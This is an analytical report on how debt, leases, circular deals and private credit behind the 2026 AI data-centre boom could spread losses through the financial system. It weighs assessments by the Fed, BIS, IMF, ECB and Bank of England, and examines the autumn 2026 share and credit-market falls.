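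The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together have more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. Their recorded debt is only about $800 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated a similar total, $3.18 trillion, from the companies' filings, but the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

| Obligation (mid-2026) | Amount |
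|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Leases that have not yet started | $1.14 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion |

Most of this is rent and orders for things the companies expect to use. The total also counts payments due over many years at face value. At an interest rate of 8%, $1 trillion paid in equal parts over 20 years is worth about $490 billion today. The Fed warns against comparing this total directly with debt.

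The leases matter to the financial system mainly because developers borrow against them. A developer with weak credit can get a large loan if Microsoft has agreed to rent the building. The lender is then relying on Microsoft's promise, so the loan's safety depends on how hard it is for Microsoft to get out of the lease. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that long leases in the industry contain exit clauses and that companies usually disclose the terms of such deals poorly, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

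### Loans against chips and circular financing

Some smaller companies borrow against the chips themselves. materialtech's *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine* names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda. In May 2024 CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion from a group of lenders led by the private equity firm Blackstone. Chips are poor collateral for a long loan because they lose value quickly, so a sensible lender requires repayment within a few years and looks closely at the contracts of the customers who will rent the chips.

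Chip makers sometimes guarantee the future value of chips used to secure loans, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains. This shifts some of the risk from the lender to the chip maker. If demand for AI fell, used chips would get cheaper everywhere at once, so the chip maker would have to pay on many guarantees while selling fewer new chips. There is no published total for loans secured on chips.

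In circular financing, a supplier, such as a chip maker, invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys its products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

Deals in which a supplier funds its customer can be sound, though critics sometimes describe them as a trick to inflate sales. Breweries have long lent money to pubs that sell their beer, and the arrangement works as long as people drink the beer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised to invest in it. But a supplier can lose twice from one event. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer as well as its investment.

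Nvidia took on a much larger risk of this kind in August 2026, when it guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or persistently fails to pay, and the guarantee shrinks over 20 years. The limit is less than Nvidia's profit in its last full financial year, so Nvidia could cover the full amount if its profit stayed at that level. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail when many other AI companies were also cutting their orders, and Nvidia's profit would then be much lower. Cape Fear Advisors' $115 billion excludes this guarantee, which Nvidia signed seven weeks after the date of the Fed's figures.

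### Who holds the risk

Shareholders take the first losses on almost all of the building, followed by lenders, and most of the money they lend belongs to savers. Mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks could all lose money on AI debt, according to EconoTimes. The largest technology companies have also been borrowing heavily in Europe (Dina, 2026, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*), so not all the buyers of this debt are American.

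The riskier debt is mostly outside banks. The Fed found it in high-yield bond funds (which lend to companies with weak credit), life insurers and private debt funds. The private debt funds include business development companies, American funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses and often take money from ordinary investors. Apollo also owns Athene, an insurer that sells annuities to American retirees and invests in loans that Apollo arranges, so retirees can depend on private loans without knowing it.

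The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and the utilities involved. That is the most they could lose, and it includes loans to strong companies that would probably repay even after a crash. If the banks lost 10% of it, they would lose about $100 billion. American banks together earn more than $250 billion in a normal year, so they could absorb such a loss if it were spread fairly evenly. A bank with far more than its share could still be in trouble, and the published total doesn't show how the exposure is divided among the banks.

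### A data centre with two layers of debt

Banks can stay fairly safe despite so much lending because they are repaid before other investors. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and its owners put in $2 billion and borrow $8 billion from a private credit fund. The fund raised $4 billion of that from its investors and borrowed the other $4 billion from banks. If the owners default and the fund sells the data centre, the banks are repaid first, then the fund's investors, and the owners keep anything that remains.

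| Fall in the data centre's value | Sale price | Owners lose | Fund's investors lose | Banks lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 billion | $2 billion (all) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 40% | $6 billion | $2 billion (all) | $2 billion (half) | Nothing |
| 60% | $4 billion | $2 billion (all) | $4 billion (all) | Nothing |
| 80% | $2 billion | $2 billion (all) | $4 billion (all) | $2 billion (half) |

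This supports Bessent. If the banks had lent the whole $8 billion directly, they would have started losing money once the data centre's value fell by more than 20%. With the fund in between, they lose nothing until it falls by more than 60%. Debt totals can also mislead. In this example, the owners' debt and the fund's debt add up to $12 billion, although the data centre cost only $10 billion.

Ordinary wear alone can cause a fall of nearly 40%. With the same even split as before between 5-year chips and 20-year buildings, after three years the chips are worth $2 billion and the rest $4.25 billion, so the data centre has lost 37.5% of its value. The lenders are safe only if the owners have been repaying the loan at least as fast as the value has fallen.

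The example also assumes that the fund's investors leave their money in. Suppose they withdraw $1 billion before any trouble starts, and the fund borrows that amount from the banks to repay them. The banks have now lent $5 billion and begin to lose money after a fall of 50%. Investors who leave early get their money back in full, so even a rumour can be a good reason to leave.

Most private credit funds limit withdrawals, which makes a run on them slower than a run on a bank. Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks* reports that some of the biggest funds used those limits in early 2026. The Fed's November report found that business development companies were still restricting withdrawals. The limits protect funds from having to sell loans cheaply, but Bessent himself says people panic when a fund threatens to block withdrawals.

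A lender's rules can also force a fund to sell. Suppose the banks limit the fund's debt to half the value of its assets, and the fund starts at that limit, with $4 billion of debt and a single asset, a loan worth $8 billion. If the loan's value falls to $6 billion, the fund must sell $2 billion of assets, a third of what it has left, and use the money to repay $2 billion of its debt. It then has $2 billion of debt against $4 billion of assets. The banks haven't lost anything, but if many funds sell at the same time, prices fall further and more funds break the rule.

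Data centres might well fail together, because they share many of the same risks. If a fund has lent to 20 of them, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that seven or more fail is about 1 in 30,000. If all 20 depend on the same AI developer and fail when it does, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they all fail. The fund looks equally diversified in both cases, and on average one data centre fails, so an outsider can't tell the cases apart without knowing who the tenants are.

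### Defaults and forced sales

Losses would spread most directly if borrowers defaulted. The Fed estimated outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. If a tenth of it defaulted and lenders recovered half, they would lose about $55 billion. That is a large loss, but the banks coped with WorldCom's $41 billion bankruptcy.

Private loans are harder to assess. Direct lending funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, manage more than $1 trillion, and about 15% of their lending goes to AI and information technology, according to the BIS figures in Lichtenberg. That suggests at least $150 billion in such loans, though some of it is for ordinary software companies. The funds had quadrupled this lending in five years.

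The missing information is mostly about how lenders are linked. Vigna (2026) warns in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that banks are lending more to a private credit market that even the Fed can't see clearly. The BIS also warned that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once. If chips worth $100 million secure two loans of $80 million each, each lender thinks it is well protected, but together they will lose at least $60 million if the borrower has nothing else. Warren's disclosure bill would require lenders to report their collateral, which might reveal such cases.

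A fund that needs cash quickly can't easily sell a private loan, so it may have to sell government bonds or Microsoft shares instead. That spreads losses to people who never lent to a data centre.

Credit downgrades can also force investors to sell. Oracle, which had $149 billion of long-term debt in July, is rated one step above "junk", the rating for companies with a substantial risk of default. Many bond funds and insurers have rules that limit how much junk debt they may hold, so another downgrade could make some of them sell Oracle's bonds at the same time. Other investors could buy the bonds, but probably only at a lower price.

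No one has a good estimate of how much selling an AI crash would force. The amount depends on the terms of private loans and on how much the funds have borrowed. Funds estimate the value of loans that don't trade, so the first sale may show that their estimates were too high. Fed governor Michael Barr said this opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell sound funds from weak ones may withdraw from both.

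### Idle suppliers and a halt in investment

If the hyperscalers cut their orders, the companies that built factories, power lines and generators for them would be left with equipment nobody needed. Many contracts protect suppliers by making the customer pay whether or not it takes the goods. Alphabet has committed $707 billion to supplies, energy and content, and Nvidia has committed $279 billion to supplies and manufacturing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. As long as Alphabet and Nvidia can pay, these contracts move the loss from their suppliers to them.

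Builders and engineers are more exposed. The BIS described their balance sheets as "comparatively weak", and they earn nothing from a data centre that a customer cancels before signing the contract. Utilities are safer because regulators usually let them recover the cost of a power station from all their customers. If a data centre closes after ten years and the power station has a 40-year life, households may pay much of the station's remaining cost through their bills, which protects the utility's lenders but spreads the loss. Utilities and data centres often keep their contracts confidential, so it is hard to know how much of this risk households carry.

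A halt in investment would hurt the economy even if every borrower repaid. If the five largest builders cut a third of the $828 billion they planned to spend in 2026, spending would fall by $276 billion, or about 0.9% of US output. The direct effect on America would be smaller, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centres are abroad. But construction workers who lost their jobs would spend less, adding to the effect.

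BIS economists offer an explanation for why companies might all stop building at the same time. They modelled the boom as a contest in which each company spends heavily because it expects only a few winners. If five companies each spend $18 billion for an equal chance at a $100 billion prize, each can expect to win $20 billion on average, so the bet looks worthwhile. But if the prize turns out to be worth $80 billion, the group has spent $90 billion to win it, and all five have the same reason to cut back at once.

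Smaller companies could have to stop building earlier. When technology shares fell on 22 October, one investor partly blamed reported remarks by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, about a financing bottleneck for smaller AI companies. A neocloud with no spare cash can't keep building if lenders refuse its next loan, even if its existing data centres are full. How much construction would be cut depends on how many orders companies could cancel, and the exit clauses in their contracts are mostly private.

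### Household spending

People also spend less when their shares fall. Economists often estimate the effect at a few cents a year for each dollar of lost wealth. At 3 cents, a $2 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US output. The Nasdaq-100 was on course to lose slightly more than $2 trillion in October 2026, so the drop in spending after a month like that should do little harm.

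A crash that erased $20 trillion, roughly 30% of the US stock market's value, would at the same rate reduce spending by $600 billion, or about 2% of output. That could cause a recession, even if the crash wasn't systemic by the 2009 definition.

These figures are probably somewhat too high for the United States, because foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares and would bear part of the loss. But American households' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, according to the BIS, so a given percentage fall now costs them more. The richest tenth own most of those shares and can usually keep spending after a bad year, but they also account for a large part of American spending.

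Losses that spread through share prices are the easiest to measure, because those prices are public. Private loans add a smaller and slower effect. A saver whose pension or annuity depends on them may not learn of a loss for months, because the fund's own managers estimate what the loans are worth.

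## How serious do central banks and economists judge the risk?

Between June and November 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England each published an assessment of the AI boom. They broadly agree that AI shares are expensive, and some warn that a fall in their prices would slow the economy. All five think a fall could damage the financial system, but none predicts that it would.

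A central bank's warning is weak evidence by itself. Stability reports exist to list dangers, and a central bank gets much more blame for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes. Each body's measurements and the amount of damage it expects are more informative.

### Expensive shares

In its November report, the Fed judged that valuations in most markets were near the top of their historical range, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. It found that the equity premium, the extra return investors can expect from shares over safe bonds, was near the bottom of its range. If safe bonds pay 5% and investors expect 7% from shares, the premium is two percentage points a year, and one bad month may persuade investors that this is too little for the risk of a crash.

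The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its June annual report, calculates how fast profits at the 30 largest companies in the S&P 500 would have to grow to justify their share prices. The required growth was well above the historical norm, and often above even what technology companies had achieved when they were young and small.

The Bank of England said in late November that share prices still looked too high on some measures, even after large recent falls. It added that they depended heavily on technology companies making the profits that investors expected from AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly attributes current prices to "very ambitious earnings expectations". The ECB thinks competition from cheaper AI models could upset those expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market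 turmoil* (2026).

金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reports that the IMF also lists overvalued AI assets among the main risks to markets. All five bodies therefore think prices are high or depend on optimistic forecasts. These are not five independent judgments, since the bodies study the same prices and their officials meet regularly.

Lichtenberg notes that the BIS stops short of calling the boom a bubble. A central bank can see that a forecast will be hard to meet without knowing that it is wrong.

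Investors have been more willing to use the word "bubble". In a Bank of America survey in October 2025, 54% of fund managers said AI shares were in one. That survey is more than a year old, and profits have grown a lot since.

In March 2026 the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom over the next five years would substantially reduce the share values of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by the experts' confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed, according to the Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The Chicago economist Anil Kashyap doubted that large organisations could change as fast as the gloomiest scenario required. The poll concerned the risk that some shares could fall because AI succeeds, so it offers little evidence about whether AI companies are overpriced.

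### The cost to the economy

The BIS compares the AI boom with four earlier ones: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom era. Each time, a technology that worked attracted more money than its profits could justify. Investment then fell, and a recession followed.

The BIS gives no figure for the size of the downturn it would expect now. Its precedents don't provide one either, because those recessions varied so much in severity. American output barely fell in 2001 but fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

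Much of that difference came from the banks. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and the survivors cut their lending. The canal and railway busts hurt lenders too. Eight American states defaulted in the early 1840s after borrowing heavily for canals and banks. British investors had usually paid only a deposit on their railway shares and owed the rest in instalments, so many were short of cash when a financial crisis came in 1847. An AI bust could therefore cause anything from a mild to a very deep recession, depending on how badly it hurts lenders.

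The comparison has weaknesses. The recessions had other causes, such as the bad harvests before the crisis of 1847. The BIS also chose four booms that ended in recession, and not all booms do. American oil companies borrowed heavily in the early 2010s to drill with new fracking methods, and more than 100 North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 after the oil price collapsed. The United States avoided a recession, partly because cheap oil helped drivers and businesses in other industries. Cheap computing after an AI bust would help AI's customers in the same way.

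BIS economists also modelled an AI bust. In one scenario, hyperscalers and AI developers break up some of their partnerships and sell debt at fire-sale prices. In adverse cases, the industry as a whole gets back less than it invested. The model estimates the industry's losses but not the fall in national output.

Gita Gopinath, who had recently left as the IMF's second most senior official, estimated in an October 2025 essay for The Economist that a crash as large as the dotcom one would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's US output. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion. Americans would spend less, which would take about two percentage points off US growth even before any fall in investment.

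Her figure is close to the 2% of output that the 3-cent rule of thumb gives for a $20 trillion loss. Foreign losses would be far larger than those of 2000 to 2002, because foreigners now own many more American shares and US companies make up about 64% of the main global share index. The effects would vary a lot between countries, as the gains so far have, according to *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin from July.

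Gopinath's estimate covers lost wealth and spending. It doesn't depend on any bank failing, so Bessent could accept it and still say he saw no systemic problem.

The Fed says disappointing profits could lower share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment, weakening the economy, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The Fed, the BIS and Gopinath all say outright that a fall in share prices could slow growth. The IMF, the ECB and the Bank of England each credit AI with supporting growth in 2026, which implies the same.

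### Damage to the financial system

The IMF published its assessment on 13 October, eight days before Bessent's interview. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises it. IMF staff studied 14 circular financing deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and the recipients promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases in return.

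Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from deals in which suppliers finance their customers. If a customer got into trouble, the supplier would lose expected sales, its stake in the customer would be worth less, and the debt in the deal would become riskier.

The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a severe shock to the world economy. Most would come through it, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the previous year's test. These banks wouldn't necessarily fail. A bank short of capital usually has to stop paying dividends and lend less, which is bad for its customers but much better than a collapse. The 22% is a measure of banks' general strength rather than of the harm AI could do to them, because Vamvakidis and Wu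 don't describe the test as an AI crash.

The IMF's policy advice is a better guide than the test to how seriously it takes the risk. It wants regulators to limit leverage in AI finance and private credit, in part by making banks hold more capital against their exposure to both and capping how much they can lend there. These measures would be expensive, which suggests the IMF thinks losses could spread beyond shareholders.

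The Bank of England made the strongest statement about how losses might spread. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is complex because builders now combine bonds, private loans, leases and guarantees. It is circular because suppliers fund their own customers, and opaque because many of the terms are private. The committee was concerned that this financing ties together companies and lenders around the world, making stress in one place increasingly likely to reach another.

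The Bank of England put the big cloud companies' total potential exposure, including debt, leases, orders and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is not an estimate of losses. The Fed's figures for a slightly different group of companies add up to about $3.8 trillion.

The committee also worried that several things could go wrong at once. AI companies' demand for funding may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which strains indebted governments and hedge funds that have borrowed to buy government bonds. A fund might pledge $100 million of ten-year bonds as security for a $95 million loan. If yields then rise from 5% to 6%, the bonds will be worth only about $93 million and the lender will want more security. The fund may have to sell AI shares to raise the cash when higher interest rates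 have already made those shares less valuable.

The ECB was less worried about euro-area banks, which it thinks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets and enough capital and cash to absorb shocks. But these banks have strong links to investment funds and other non-banks that are more exposed. European investors also own AI debt directly, because American technology companies have been selling bonds in euros. The ECB warned that "a shift in the AI narrative" could cause prices to fall abruptly, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

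The Fed sees two possible outcomes in a downturn. Large companies that have guaranteed smaller companies' debts might absorb the losses and protect everyone else, or they might owe much more on those guarantees than they can comfortably pay. Both could happen at different times, since a company that can easily cover one failed tenant may not be able to cover ten.

The BIS described the most damaging path, in which a fall in AI shares makes lenders nervous about companies in general. Private credit funds lend mainly to small and medium-sized companies, which provide a large share of jobs, so a credit crunch there could do a lot of harm. The BIS also noted that shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply together, though they did in 2008 and March 2020.

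Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, thinks an AI correction could happen much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit. That is plausible for hedge funds, whose lenders can demand cash within days, but less convincing for private credit, where limits on withdrawals slow the outflow of money.

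### Why some expect the losses to be contained

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, made one of the clearest arguments on Bessent's side in October 2025, when he told Reuters that the AI boom might end in a dotcom-style bust but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies weren't paying for it with debt. Shareholders would lose money, but the losses would not necessarily reach the banks. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice-chair, said much the same the following month, though he warned that this could change if companies borrowed more.

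The industry borrowed more, and by October 2026 the IMF was warning about its leverage. Gourinchas's reasoning is still sound, but its premise about borrowing is no longer true.

Estimates of the scale of AI borrowing depend on which companies are counted. The Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies' AI bonds will make up only about 8% of investment-grade corporate bond sales in 2026, Dow Jones reports. The Fed puts the share at 31% because it counts many more AI borrowers and excludes banks and other financial companies from the total.

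*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) offered a more up-to-date defence. The three BIS economists expected companies to rely increasingly on debt, especially private credit, but still thought that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". The BIS cited their work in its later annual report but was noticeably more worried. Even so, their paper shows that one can take the debt seriously without expecting a crisis.

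They also noticed that share prices had run far ahead of what the debt market implied. Shareholders and lenders may still agree about the companies' prospects. If a company is equally likely to end up worth $200 or nothing, its shares can reasonably be worth a lot today because shareholders get the whole gain if it succeeds. A lender gets back only the loan plus interest if the company succeeds and loses everything if it fails, so the lender charges a high rate.

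At a conference in Italy in October 2025, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called AI an "industrial bubble", which he considered much less harmful than a banking bubble like the one that burst in 2008. He said investors in 1990s biotechnology lost money, but society kept the drugs. Bezos isn't a neutral observer, because he owns a large part of Amazon, which is spending $220 billion in a year. His distinction is still useful, although an industrial bubble can become a banking one if enough of the money is borrowed.

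The best support for Bessent comes from the institutions that issued the warnings. The Fed found American banks sound, with capital close to record levels, and judged overall household and business debt to be moderate. It also found that hedge funds' leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013, so the reassuring findings are mostly about banks. The Bank of England's committee was confident enough in British banks to lower its capital benchmark for them in December 2025.

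| | Are AI-related prices high? | Would a fall slow the economy? | Would a fall break the financial system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes | Probably, judging by earlier booms | It could |
| IMF | Yes | Implied | It could, though most banks are resilient |
| Bank of England | Yes, on some measures | Implied | It could, and the danger is growing |
| ECB | They rest on very ambitious forecasts | Implied | It could, mainly through non-banks |
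| Federal Reserve | Yes | It could | It could, unless large companies absorb the losses |
| Gopinath (2025) | Not her main question | Yes, by about two percentage points | No estimate |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Shares are far ahead of debt prices | Moderate risk | Moderate risk |
| Gourinchas (2025) | A bust is possible | Shareholders would lose | Unlikely |

Only a claim in the table's last column can directly contradict Bessent, and nobody in the table answers that column's question with a plain yes. Five official bodies say the system could break, which is a reason to prepare but not a forecast. The Bank of England comes closest to disagreeing with him, because it describes links that already exist and are getting stronger. The Treasury analysts' draft gives a similar warning.

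### AI debt or AI hacking?

According to the Fed's November report, 87% of market professionals surveyed in September and October named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The next most common answers were a general fall in risky assets (52%), higher long-term interest rates (48%), and cyberattacks and government debt (43% each).

The Fed usually asks only about two dozen people these questions. The percentages match 20, 12, 11 and 10 out of 23 respondents. If 23 people did respond, each accounts for more than four percentage points, but the rise from 50% to 87% is too large to be explained by who happened to answer.

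The 87% also includes people worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, not only those who fear a bubble, because the Fed grouped together everyone who mentioned AI. The title of International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) is misleading, because AI was the risk people mentioned most often, but they expected cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt to do the most damage.

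In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI models the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board. He told banks and technology companies to prepare for an attack that disrupts many firms at once. The financial system relies on a few outside technology providers, so a fault in one could stop payments at hundreds of banks.

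"Most immediate" is a judgement about timing. A month later Bailey also warned that the AI boom could bring market shocks, saying that "not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026). But his letter does suggest that AI attacks on payment networks, which Bessent had worried about since at least June, were a serious danger.

In more than 70% of the cases reported in 2026 by October, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had any real chance to fix it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. That share had more than doubled since 2021. Martin noted at the start of September that software makers were issuing more fixes and that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws widely.

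The British government's list of national risks includes an attack that overwrites the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might all try to withdraw their money, even from banks that had never lent to data centres.

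## Did the share falls of autumn 2026 spread through the financial system?

The central banks were mostly describing what could happen. Investors sold AI shares heavily before and after Bessent's interview, and the resulting falls give a little evidence of the actual effects. If the financial system were fragile, some of the damage should have reached banks, lenders and companies that have little to do with AI.

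### How far shares fell

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record on 6 October. It then lost 4.5% in the week to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Earnings Put AI Spending Under Scrutiny After Tech Stock Slide* (2026). Semiconductor shares had fallen about 12% since the start of the month but were still up 57% for the year.

Bessent spoke on the following Wednesday. On Thursday 22 October, Meta fell about 8% after announcing its new class of shares, but Reuters reported that the main US indexes were still near their records. A week later, Alphabet had its largest one-day percentage fall ever after disappointing results in search advertising, and on 30 October the Composite had its worst day since June.

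Press reports usually give dollar losses for the narrower Nasdaq 100. Its companies lost more than $1 trillion on 30 October, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. That loss is included in the roughly $2 trillion they lost over the month.

| Period | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq 100 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 16 October | −4.5% | | −1.9% |
| 22 October | −2.6% | | |
| 30 October | −2.9% | | −1.8% |
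| October, shortly before the month's last close | | −5.8% | |
| 5 November | −5.5% | −6.4% | −4.4% |
| 20 November | | −5.6% | |
| Week to 20 November | −10.0% | | −8.6% |

The worst days came in November. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships in the elections of 3 November, and many of their candidates had promised to restrict data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), or $2.3 trillion according to 界面's *纳斯达克100指数收跌6.5%，市值蒸发2.3万亿美元，AI产业链遭重挫* (2026). 界面 also reports that semiconductor shares fell 12%, their largest fall since 2020.

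The wider market seems to have quickly regained most of what it lost on 5 November. At its lowest that month the S&P 500 was just under 10% below its peak, and it fell 8.6% in the week to 20 November, so it must have been within about 2% of its peak when that week began. The Nasdaq 100 then lost another $2.1 trillion on 20 November, according to 东方财富网's *纳斯达克100指数收盘暴跌5.6% 市值蒸发2.1万亿美元* (2026).

By then, congressional committees and federal prosecutors were investigating Nvidia's role in sending advanced chips to China, and its finance chief was temporarily running the company. Mark (2026) reports in a blog post, *Nvidia got its bounce. Credit markets aren’t buying the whole story*, that Nvidia's shares jumped 31% on 23 November and fell more than 6% the next day. If those figures are right, investors were very unsure what one of the world's most valuable companies was worth.

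### AI, interest rates and politics

Part of the fall came from higher interest rates rather than doubts about AI. Inflation was 3.7% in September, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.15% on 19 October. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits, and they also hurt neoclouds by raising the interest on the money those companies have to keep borrowing.

But rates can't easily explain why health care companies and makers of household goods gained in the week to 16 October while technology companies fell. Meta and Alphabet also had their worst days straight after reporting their own results and plans.

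France had a separate crisis in October, with street unrest and rising borrowing costs. On 19 October the main French share index fell 1.1%, and officials counted at least 3,000 damaged or looted businesses. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.1% the same day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than France was worrying the owners of AI shares.

The elections hurt AI shares but lifted much of the rest of the market. Many AI shares fell on 4 November, even though the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had its best day since April 2025 (Conlon, Leask and colleagues, *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points*, 2026). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Goldman Sachs didn't expect new federal restrictions, but thought local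 bans could affect about 45% of all planned US capacity (华尔街见闻, *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积*, 2026).

A delay in profits can by itself justify a large fall in share prices. If investors require a return of 8% and every future payout arrives a year late, a share loses about 7.4% of its value (1 − 1/1.08). The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, but most of its companies faced far less than a year's delay in all their profits, so investors were probably also reconsidering how much profit AI would bring. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* lists high valuations among investors' worries that day. The fall is still poor evidence that shares had been in a bubble, because much of it followed real news.

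### What happened to borrowers

Signs of systemic stress would be healthy companies struggling to borrow, banks refusing to lend to one another, or investors selling even the safest assets to get cash.

The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a government bond of the same length, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Goldman put the average spread for investment-grade companies, the safer borrowers, at about 89 basis points on 4 November, just below its March high. It rose by 11 basis points during the S&P 500's fall of nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). At that increase, a company borrowing $1 billion would pay about $1.1 million more a year. The spread reached about 600 basis points in late 2008 and about 400 in March 2020.

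The largest AI companies could also still borrow large sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week around the election. But investors were demanding higher yields. In early November, new AI bonds had to yield about 18 basis points more than comparable existing bonds, while other companies' new bonds offered less than 7 extra. On a $25 billion bond, the difference of about 11 basis points costs about $28 million a year. Microsoft, which had just sold a bond of about that size, earned nearly $134 billion in its last financial year.

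Neoclouds were in a much worse position. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price rises when investors think default is more likely. On 5 November the price of five-year swaps on CoreWeave, a neocloud, reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, so protecting $10 million of its debt cost about $1.27 million a year.

The price gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. Suppose lenders would recover 40% of their money and lose the other 60%. Then

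$$\text{yearly chance of default} \approx \frac{\text{yearly price of protection}}{\text{share of debt lost}} = \frac{12.7\%}{60\%} \approx 21\%$$

At 21% a year, the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years is about 69% (1 − 0.79⁵). The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of protection charge extra for taking the risk. Intel's swaps also reached a record that day, but at 149.7 basis points they implied only about a 12% chance of default over five years.

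On CNBC on 28 October, Bessent called the neoclouds a small part of the whole. Investors' response so far supports him. They evidently thought CoreWeave might fail, but they barely changed what they charged strong companies to borrow.

The exception was the weakest companies, rated CCC, near the bottom of the credit scale. By late November their spreads had passed 1,200 basis points. With government bonds paying around 5%, a CCC company would pay about 17% to borrow, and few businesses earn enough to afford that for long. CCC companies work in many industries, so the stress wasn't confined to AI. But rising interest rates would squeeze them regardless of AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in spreads came from the fall in AI shares.

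### Government bonds, banks and private credit

Investors bought US government bonds on 22 October and rushed to buy them again on 20 November, according to 凤凰网财经's *贝森特公开叫板美联储* (2026). Investors normally do this when shares fall, but in March 2020 they rushed to sell the bonds instead. The buying also lowers the government's borrowing costs, which helps other borrowers a little.

There is less evidence about banks. The Straits Times lists chip makers, neoclouds, data centre operators and power companies as the biggest losers on 5 November. The list includes no banks, but the article is about AI shares and might not have mentioned them.

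Some people did rush to withdraw cash in the week to 20 November, but because technical faults had left thousands of customers struggling to use their banks, not because of the share falls. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 22 November, Bessent blames security updates, including one at JPMorgan, and compares them to a vaccine that leaves you with a sore arm. An outage can frighten depositors more than a fall in Nvidia's shares because they discover it when they try to pay for something.

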